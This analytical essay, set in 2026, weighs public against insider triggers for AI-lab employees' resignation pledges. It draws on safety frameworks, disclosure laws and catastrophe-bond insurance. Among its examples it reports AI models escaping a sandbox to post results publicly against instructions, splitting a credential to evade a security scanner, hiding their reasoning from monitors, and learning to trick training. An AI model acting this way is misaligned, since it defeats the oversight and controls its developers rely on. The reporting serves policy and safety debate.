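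It is much harder to agree on whether the lab should have released the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its own safety policy. Within days The Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required. If so, OpenAI had probably also broken SB 53, which makes large labs follow their own frameworks.

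The disputed safeguards aim to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It interprets its framework as requiring them only for a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on proxy tests and expert judgement.

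The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, also read the framework and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Everyone could see the release and the High label. But if a pledge's red line had been "the lab releases a model without the safeguards its framework requires", signers would have needed to decide what a disputed rule meant and then how long the model could work alone, and the public evidence settled neither point.

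A more literal condition would have avoided the argument: "the lab labels a model High for cybersecurity and releases it without stating that these safeguards are in place." Signers could check that by reading the system card, the document a lab publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The lab could avoid triggering the condition by falsely stating that the safeguards are in place, but it would be taking a legal risk. SB 53, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

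Outsiders can test some safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and that automated monitors send suspicious traffic to a model with weaker hacking skills. Customers can see whether the model refuses a request, but not whether OpenAI monitors it for sabotage of the company's own research.

Readers of a system card depend on the lab's account for most other facts, and that account may not convince them. The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that several of OpenAI's claims about what Astra cannot do go beyond the evidence in the card.

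Admissions are more reliable, because a lab has little reason to invent its own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its policy, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Employees who had pledged to resign if the lab admitted missing a requirement of its framework would have had to resign over that three-day delay.

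### Changes to a safety framework

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had maintained since September 2023. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level, and to pause if it could not introduce them in time. The new version dropped the pledge to pause.

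Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post the same day: its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had acted slowly, and it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

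An employee needed no special access to discover any of this. Anthropic (2026) keeps every version of the policy on a public page, so anyone could compare the old text with the new. The comparison took some work because Anthropic provides marked-up copies for four smaller revisions but not for version 3.0, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite.

The two texts prove that Anthropic withdrew a promise, but not that it had trained a model that would have required a pause under the old policy. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the levels where the hardest requirements would apply. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, though it found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out. A signer could reasonably suspect that Anthropic dropped the pledge because it expected to need a pause soon,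 but the published texts can't confirm that.

Some people who had taken the old pledge as binding saw the change as a broken promise. Anthropic says it always planned the policy as a living document. Signers could avoid this argument by quoting a specific sentence from the policy in their pledge and promising to act if that sentence is removed.

Signers should not promise to act on every change to the policy. Anthropic has revised it seven times since 2023, and some of the revisions add oversight. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Version 3.3, a month later, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Most signers would need a specialist to tell them whether that made the threshold easier or harder to reach.

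A lab can also disable a pledge's other triggers by changing its framework. The invented lab's first clause concerns training without "the safeguards that its safety framework requires". If the lab removes a safeguard from the framework on Monday, it can train without that safeguard on Tuesday, and the clause does not apply. Signers can prevent this by attaching to the pledge a copy of the framework as it stood when they signed.

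They also have to say which framework they mean, because some labs now have two. In February The Midas Project relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under California law. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. California requires a large developer to publish any material change to its legal framework, with a justification, within 30 days. That deadline may not apply to the voluntary documents, which often contain the stronger promises.

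Even if a pledge names the right document, that document may contain little that signers can enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many commitments were missing or vague. Several labs have since rewritten their frameworks. If a framework does not say what a safeguard must achieve, signers cannot easily show that the lab failed to provide it.

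### Capability designations

When OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity, on 1 September 2026, it also published the definition it had used. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
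- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI described some of its evidence. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

The Critical label is fairly good evidence that Astra is dangerous, since it committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards and invited scrutiny, although it also advertised a powerful product. It is not evidence of misconduct, because OpenAI's framework allows the company to develop and release a Critical model if the safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI said that Astra's were. The company also reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and had held back a large training run until 28 August. The pledge's trigger therefore needs a condition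 about safeguards as well as a designation.

The company also decides when to make a designation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) appeared on 25 July, four days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Calvin told Fortune that the model involved looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, agreed, saying "I think a plain reading of it would say yes". OpenAI did not call any model Critical until September, and that model had played no part in the attack. If Calvin and Johnston were right, the first Critical model would not have triggered a pledge that depended on an official designation.

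A company can also designate a model as having reached a threshold before confirming that it has. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company was treating the model as High although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold.

### Contracts, findings and press reports

A government contract has two parties, so the lab cannot fully control when the public learns of it. Google's April agreement with the Pentagon became public through a leak. A contract is firmer evidence than an executive's assurance because it establishes what the lab has agreed to allow. It makes a good trigger when the pledge's signers object to the agreement itself, though they may see only the terms that reporters obtained.

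A regulator's finding would usually be stronger evidence than anything the lab publishes, since investigators can demand internal records and the lab does not write the conclusion. But signers might wait indefinitely for one. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex, and there seems to have been no public finding against a lab under SB 53 by November 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would have to start from media reports, whistleblowers' tips or the Attorney General's own suspicions. The lack of a finding is therefore weak evidence that a lab has behaved well. Even a successful investigation could end in a settlement in which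 the company admits nothing.

Press reports arrive sooner, but the company can contest them, as OpenAI did when the Financial Times reported the end of its Preparedness team. The newspaper did not withdraw its report, but the two sides disagreed less than their statements suggested. According to The Next Web, neither disputed that separate senior staff now handled biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI said these staff reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team, had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

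If a pledge had said "OpenAI disbands its Preparedness team", signers would have had to decide whether this reorganisation amounted to disbanding it. A trigger such as "nobody has held the post of Head of Preparedness for 60 days" would have been easier to check. OpenAI's legal framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, and staff could probably tell from the company directory whether the post was filled. But this trigger would be less relevant, because OpenAI could fill the post and give its holder no authority. A company can also have good reasons to spread risk assessment across teams, since this puts the assessors closer to the engineers building the models.

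### Documents that do not appear

The invented lab's second clause applies when a safety report is missing, which anyone can notice. To act on it, signers also have to show that the lab owed the report. A second dispute about OpenAI shows how hard this can be when only part of a document is missing.

OpenAI's legal framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes tiers from one to three for rating how serious a risk is. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI said that it was "confident" it had complied, and that the Preparedness Framework,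 which it had used to assess these models, remained the foundation of its approach.

Readers can check the allegation against the framework's text, which partly supports each side. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it discretion, and it sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation. The omission hardly matters for cyber offence, because the definition of tier three is almost word for word the definition of Critical, so anyone can work out that Astra belongs in tier three.

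Loss of control is the strongest part of The Midas Project's case. The group says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, so the system cards offer no substitute for the missing tier. Yet OpenAI says in its legal framework that it estimates the severity and probability of this risk. SB 53 requires a large developer, by the time it deploys a model, to publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under that framework, it should have published a summary.

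The gap has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have made the assessment but left it out of the card, which would be a failure of disclosure, or it may never have made the assessment, which would be closer to what signers fear. Neither outsiders nor most OpenAI employees can tell which happened.

A pledge can leave less room for argument by listing the contents it expects, such as "a system card with a result for loss of control". Signers would then only need to check the card for that result. They would be relying on their own list, so it wouldn't matter whether a court later agreed with OpenAI about the law.

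### What labs must publish by law

A legal duty to publish gives signers a deadline that their employer cannot simply move. California and New York have similar rules, but under both, some of the most useful information goes only to state officials. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026.

| Information from a large developer | California, in force since January 2026 | New York, from January 2027 |
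|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public |
| Material change to the framework, with reasons | Public within 30 days | Public within 30 days |
| Risk assessments for a newly deployed model | Public summary by the day of deployment | Public summary by the day of deployment |
| Risk assessments for models used internally | State officials only, normally every three months | State officials only, normally every three months |
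| Critical safety incidents | State officials, within 15 days | State officials, within 72 hours |

The California Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the 15-day limit.

Signers can use the first three rows, and on the day of a deployment they can check whether the lab's report leaves out its risk assessments. The last two rows concern internal use and accidents, which are closer to what many signers would want to prevent. New York exempts reports on both from its public records law, so signers could not get them by asking the state.

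Labs may also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years and, where those concerns allow, describe what they removed and why. A signer can therefore usually see that the lab removed something and what kind of thing it was.

European rules give signers less to read. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires labs to publish information, while the EU AI Act has them disclose similar information directly to regulators. OpenAI describes its legal framework as the public summary of the fuller safety framework it maintains under the EU's code of practice for AI companies. OpenAI promises to draft and carry out a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed that framework, but it does not promise to publish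 the plan.

Some incidents may not reach even the state. New York counts an incident as critical in four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

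The break-ins of 2026 appear to have hurt nobody, and most happened during tests. If New York's law had been in force, only the fourth situation could plausibly have covered them, and the labs could have argued that it did not.

In August, OpenAI proposed widening California's SB 53 to require labs to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out the law, concludes that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

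Better reporting to the state would help officials more than signers. California will publish only anonymised summaries of incident reports, starting in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. New York's first annual report, due in 2028, will remove names and combine incidents from different companies. A signer who reads in such a report that a developer lost control of a model may be unable to tell whether that developer was her employer.

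## What is lost when only public events count

Suppose the 400 signers at the invented lab delete every clause that depends on inside knowledge. They keep the clause about releasing a model without its safety report and add one about removing a named sentence from the safety framework. Their pledge becomes much easier to apply, but it no longer covers most of what the twelve evaluators might see.

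### The case for public triggers

All 400 signers can see a public event and know that the others can see it too. Nobody has to break a confidentiality agreement or guess how far a rumour has spread, and the company has no leaker to look for.

With a public trigger, managers also know what would set off the resignations and can compare their plans with the pledge's wording before they decide, which is when the signers want them to think about it. If someone misread a chart and set off an insider trigger, managers might be unable to correct the mistake without revealing confidential test results. A public trigger also makes it harder for signers to back out quietly, since none of them can claim not to have heard about the event.

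False triggers should be rarer, because everyone can read the original source instead of a colleague's version of it. Some would remain; for example, a safety report might be missing for an afternoon because somebody forgot to upload it, though a one-week grace period would solve that.

### Publication often comes after the decision

Labs often describe a safety problem after they have dealt with it. The table lists steps that two companies took for safety reasons in 2026, and what staff could still have influenced when their company described each step.

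| Step | When it happened | When the company described it | What staff could still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | February | 31 August | Later training runs |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | For about a month from April | 31 August | Later training runs |
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model | Ended several weeks before 20 July | 20 July | How far to widen access |
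| Anthropic stops its cyber evaluations | 23 July | 30 July | Conditions for restarting them |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | For several weeks in the summer | 31 August | The environments still on hold |
| Anthropic delays training its latest model | At least six weeks, still to come | 30 November | What to finish before training starts |

The OpenAI case shows that when an announcement comes late, there may be little left to influence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub, a public site. In another case, it split a credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused internal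 use, built a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions, and then restored limited access.

If a pledge had named "a model breaks out of its sandbox during internal use", signers who relied on OpenAI's announcement would have acted on 20 July. By then the company had already paused the model, changed its safeguards and resumed using it. Signers could still have demanded that outsiders test the new monitor before more staff received access. That would have been worthwhile, but much less valuable than having a say in whether to use the model with the old safeguards.

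Anthropic's decision to stop its cyber evaluations became public much faster. The company halted them on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and said so a week later, while external testing was still on hold. According to Reuters, the pause in external testing lasted "several weeks", and on 31 August the company announced that it had resumed. Signers therefore had some time to argue about the conditions for restarting.

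Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also covered much older events. In February the company saw Mythos Preview learning to trick its training process, so it went back to an earlier copy of the model. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Some of this may have come out earlier, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) treated the summer's training pause as news. Anyone who first read about the February problem on 31 August was about six months too late to affect that training run.

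On 30 November, by contrast, Anthropic announced a training delay before it happened. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. A lab has good reasons to announce its own caution early, but hardly any to announce beforehand that it will skip a safeguard. The disclosure delays in the table may therefore be shorter than those signers should expect when a lab deliberately crosses a red line.

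How much a delay matters depends on whether the harmful conduct is still going on. Suppose the invented lab trains past its danger threshold for ten weeks and publishes a system card 17 weeks after crossing it. Most signers can act only when the card is published, seven weeks after training ended, but they can still contest the model's release or its use inside the company. If someone had stolen the model's weights in the meantime, resignations would not undo the theft.

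Defenders of public triggers can reply that a pledge works mainly by deterrence. A manager who expects 400 resignations in August has a reason not to cross the line in February. This is a good reply for deliberate decisions if the manager expects the crossing to become public. It is weaker if a rival is close behind, since a lab might accept the resignations in exchange for a six-month lead.

### Risks that leave no public event

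A model can be dangerous while a lab trains it or uses it internally. Neither activity has to produce anything that outsiders can see, so a public event may never come, however long people wait. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that building and testing a model in-house becomes riskier as the model's abilities improve.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have similar worries. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between what AI can do and what people can control was widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's account of the report, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy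 the people monitoring them, and staff had found the models difficult or even impossible to control in some tests.

That report was a public event, but signers could hardly have used it as a trigger. IBTimes UK's account doesn't include model names or dates for these tests, and the employees are anonymous. A signer at Anthropic would not have known whether the worst examples came from her own company.

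Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a lab did that, a pledge that takes effect on an unsafe release would never apply to those models, even if employees used them every day. The lab would also not have to publish the risk summary that California requires at deployment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

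Internal models leave some public traces. Daily Sabah mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Anyone could infer from this that the company had a powerful model it wasn't selling, but not what safeguards were around it.

Even a public crossing can be impossible to recognise. The long-running model's GitHub post was an entry in an open competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other competitors had already seen it and used its method in record-setting entries of their own. They saw a clever piece of work and had no way of knowing that OpenAI had told the model not to post there, or that it had escaped from a sandbox to do so.

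A public trigger would also miss mistakes confined to training. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained a model on its own chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A signer might reasonably make such training a red line, but customers using the finished model would probably not notice that it had happened.

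### Penalising the lab that publishes

Suppose two labs both have a model that hides its mistakes. One publishes an incident report and loses 400 employees, while the other keeps quiet and loses none. Because the pledge depends on publication, it penalizes the lab that disclosed the problem.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six incidents as part of a new framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems hid errors. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. If signers had promised to resign over any such incident, OpenAI would have triggered the pledge by becoming more open.

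Readers already hold disclosures against the companies that make them. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi called the misalignment reports from OpenAI and Anthropic "good things" but thought their contents showed deep problems. Both judgements can be right, and a pledge that ignores the value of such reports would discourage labs from publishing them.

The incentive also affects the employees who write the reports. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October, saying the companies were not being nearly careful enough. If someone in that role had signed the pledge, any candid sentence they added might commit hundreds of colleagues to leave. They might soften a sentence to protect those colleagues, or their managers might give the job to someone who had not signed.

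If a lab publishes a crossing, it loses R from the resignations that follow. If it hides the crossing, there is a chance q that people find out anyway, and the lab then loses R plus an extra penalty L for hiding it. Hiding therefore loses the lab q(R + L) on average, so it does better by publishing only when q is greater than R/(R + L).

Suppose that, without a pledge, disclosing a crossing would cause a lab 1 unit of embarrassment, and that a discovered cover-up would bring the same embarrassment plus a penalty of 5. The lab should disclose if the chance of discovery is above 17 per cent (1/6). If a pledge raises the embarrassment from 1 to 10, that threshold rises to 67 per cent (10/15). If the law then raised the penalty for a cover-up to 30, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent (10/40). A pledge therefore discourages disclosure least where the law punishes concealment heavily or where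 the lab can't expect to keep the crossing secret.

Some people may think this problem is exaggerated because the law or the lab's reputation will compel it to publish anyway. The legal part of that argument is fairly strong for releases, since California already requires a safety framework and a public summary of risks. It is much weaker for critical incidents, which labs have to report only to officials. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the state may share such a report with the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but the public has no right to see it.

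Some incidents fall outside the reporting rules. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly.

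The wiki case also counts against relying on reputation. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI acknowledged it the day after the researchers published their findings. The researchers had findings to publish only because the agents had written on a public site, and they could not have detected a crossing inside a closed computing cluster.

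Anthropic is the best counterexample, because it disclosed break-ins that the two victims it could reach had not noticed. Admitting this was probably easier nine days after OpenAI had admitted something worse. More importantly, Anthropic faced no threat of mass resignations under a pledge when it published, so its openness is weak evidence about what a lab would do under that threat.

Anthropic has also been a listed company since 19 November, which could make it more or less open. Listed companies owe investors some disclosures, but bad news can lower the share price. On the day Axios reported the employees' fears about unreleased models, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time in premarket trading, although IBTimes UK does not claim that the report caused the fall.

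Signers could reduce the incentive to hide a crossing by promising a milder response when the lab reports it promptly. If that response harms the lab by 3 units instead of 10, and a discovered cover-up still harms it by 15, publishing does the lab less expected harm than hiding once the chance of discovery exceeds 20 per cent. This suits accidents such as the break-ins, but it would also let a lab deliberately train without a required safeguard, report it within a fortnight and face only the milder response.

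### The trade in numbers

A pledge that counts only public events misses more crossings than one that relies on insiders, but it takes effect by mistake less often. The following example uses invented numbers to show how to compare the two problems.

Suppose labs cross the red line in 20 of 100 lab-years, where a lab-year is one lab observed for one year.

- The public trigger detects 30 per cent of the crossings, which is 6. It gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other years, or 0.8. It therefore takes effect about 7 times and is right 6 times, or 88 per cent of the time.
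- The insider trigger detects 70 per cent of the crossings, which is 14. It gives a false alarm in 15 per cent of the other years, which is 12. It takes effect 26 times and is right 14 times, or 54 per cent of the time.

If signers act only when they are at least three-quarters sure, they will act on the public trigger and ignore the insider one. So the insider trigger leads to no resignations, even though it detects more than twice as many crossings.

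To satisfy those signers, a trigger must produce at least three correct alarms for every false one. With 20 crossings in 100 lab-years, the share of crossings it detects must be at least 12 times its false-alarm rate. The insider trigger would qualify if its false-alarm rate fell from 15 per cent to about 5.8 per cent and it still detected 70 per cent of crossings. The public trigger stops qualifying if its false-alarm rate rises above 2.5 per cent.

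| Change to the example | Public trigger is right | Insider trigger is right | Which one signers act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6.8 (88%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | Public |
| 5 crossings instead of 20 | 1.5 of 2.5 (61%) | 3.5 of 17.8 (20%) | Neither |
| 40 crossings instead of 20 | 12 of 12.6 (95%) | 28 of 37 (76%) | Both |
| Insider false alarms fall to 5% | 6 of 6.8 (88%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | Both |
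| Public false alarms rise to 3% | 6 of 8.4 (71%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | Neither |
| Labs publish less, so the public trigger detects only 10% | 2 of 2.8 (71%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | Neither |

Signers who believe that labs often cross the line have more reason to trust insiders. Both triggers qualify at 40 crossings, but neither does at 5. Of the 40 crossings, the insider trigger detects 28 and the public one detects 12. Signers don't know the true number of crossings, and two who disagree about it could interpret the same alarm differently.

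The last row shows that secrecy also makes the alarms less reliable. When labs publish less, the public trigger detects fewer crossings, but forgotten uploads and arguments over wording cause as many false alarms as before. Signers may then stop acting on any alarm.

Delay also reduces the public trigger's value. Suppose half of the 6 crossings it detects come to light too late to matter, and signers can tell which ones. They would act on the other 3, plus the 0.8 false alarms. They would still be right 79 per cent of the times they acted, but they would affect only 3 of the 20 crossings.

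Switching from the public trigger to the insider one adds 8 correct alarms and 11.2 false ones, so only 42 per cent of the extra alarms are correct. The switch is worthwhile only if the signers would act on a 42 per cent chance. Signers who must be just over half sure are better off with the public trigger, even though 54 per cent of the insider trigger's alarms are correct overall.

Few people would resign on those odds, but many might sign a letter asking management to explain. A pledge could use both triggers, with signers resigning after a public event and jointly demanding answers after a credible report from inside the lab. If the report were wrong, the signers would lose some goodwill with management but keep their jobs.

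### Insurance that pays on a measurement

Insurers have long faced a similar choice. Ordinary insurance pays after someone proves a loss, which can take months. Parametric insurance pays when a measurement, such as the air pressure in a storm, reaches an agreed level. It can pay much faster, but the measurement may not match the damage, so the insured can suffer a disaster and receive nothing, or receive money after a storm that did little harm. Insurers call this basis risk. The equivalent for a pledge is the missed and false triggers that occur when a public event tracks the red line poorly.

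The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how slow a carefully measured trigger can be. Investors in such a bond receive interest and lose some or all of their money if the agreed event happens. The bonds, issued in 2017, were part of a scheme to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in countries that could borrow from the World Bank;
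- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- confirmed cases above 20 per cent of all cases;
- exponential growth in cases in the countries that could borrow;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began.

Euromoney reports that the official start of the outbreak was 31 December 2019, so the bonds could not have paid before 24 March 2020. An early check in April found that cases weren't growing fast enough to trigger a payment. On 17 April, 108 days after the official start, AIR Worldwide, the independent firm that did the calculations, reported that the outbreak had met every condition. The bonds and related contracts paid $195.84 million to 64 countries, and all of the money had arrived by 30 September.

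When the trigger for the World Bank's pandemic insurance was met, the world's poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 per cent of the global total, according to the bank. ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* reports that many poor countries had trouble getting enough tests to prove they had cases. A low count could therefore mean little disease or little testing. Similarly, a lab that has reported no break-ins may not have searched its records for them. Dirk Schmelzer, whose firm had invested in the bonds, conceded that the aim of fast funding "wasn't achieved". Felix Stein, a researcher quoted by Gulf Times, called the payouts "too expensive, too slow and too small". The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

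Jamaica's $150 million bond, issued in 2024, did not pay after one hurricane and paid in full after another. The bond divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so the bond paid only if a storm's central pressure was below a box's threshold while the storm crossed that box.

Hurricane Beryl passed south of Jamaica in July 2024. Artemis put its central pressure at 959 millibars, rising to 965 as the storm weakened. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) recounts that the government declared the whole island a disaster area, but Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

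Meenan disagrees with critics who thought the bond was badly designed, and argues that Beryl was not a case of basis risk. The bond covered storms severe enough to occur once in 42 years, whereas Beryl was the fifth most damaging in 25 years. Jamaica had cheaper arrangements for storms of Beryl's size, including regional insurance that paid $26.9 million and a credit line worth $207 million. On this view, the bond worked as intended, and people were disappointed because they thought it covered more than it did. Signers could avoid similar disappointment by agreeing in advance which crossings their public trigger will miss and what they will do about them.

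In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa met the conditions for a full payout. AIR Worldwide used the storm's path and pressure as reported by the US National Hurricane Center, according to the World Bank (2025), and nine days after landfall it confirmed that Jamaica was due all $150 million. The money had arrived by December, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society.

Jamaica then bought a bond that should pay more often. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) puts its annual chance of a payout at 3.86 per cent, up from 2.34 per cent for the old one. Investors receive 6.75 per cent a year for taking on an expected annual loss of 2.48 per cent. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) describes this trade-off between a bond's cost and its likelihood of paying. Signers of a pledge who want a more sensitive trigger have to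 accept more false alarms.

The comparison with insurance fails in several ways, most of which make a public trigger less attractive for a pledge. A lab can avoid a trigger by keeping a model internal or rewording a report, whereas a hurricane can't deliberately avoid the grid box that triggers a payout. Insurers can also set thresholds from decades of storm records, while nobody has a reliable count of how often labs cross their own lines. Finally, a payout nine days after a hurricane still helps Jamaica rebuild, but signers want to prevent the harm, so an equally accurate trigger may be of little use to them if it comes after the event.

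Jamaica's bond also relied on a neutral source, not the government or the investors, to measure Melissa's strength. An AI lab, by contrast, writes the documents behind most of its public events and chooses when to publish them. A pledge would be closer to Jamaica's bond if someone independent could take the measurement inside the lab.

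## Reports to staff and access for outside reviewers

Labs already show some people safety information that they keep from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised their employees certain risk reports, and in September 2026 both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Through either arrangement, signers could learn that a lab crossed a red line without anyone leaking a test record.

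### What the two companies promise their staff

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), most staff were to get only summaries of the company's reports on what a model could do and whether its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the February rewrite that dropped the pledge to pause, introduced Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models together. It promised the full text to all employees with regular clearance. Four and a half months later, on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced that with a promise of the full text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to all regular-clearance staff.

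OpenAI made its promise in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff get | Summaries without highly sensitive information | Full Risk Reports | Risk Reports with minimal redactions | A summary of test results and recommendations, if they ask |
| A smaller group gets | Minimally redacted reports | Nothing extra | Full Risk Reports, for at least 200 people | Nothing extra |
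| Staff can report a breach | Anonymously, to the officer in charge of the policy | Anonymously or by name, with a choice of recipients | As in February | Through the company's Raising Concerns Policy |

Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it made the July change because some information is material to the risk assessment but so sensitive that access to it must be more tightly restricted, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth". Anthropic therefore accepts that the part most employees can't read may affect the judgement about risk.

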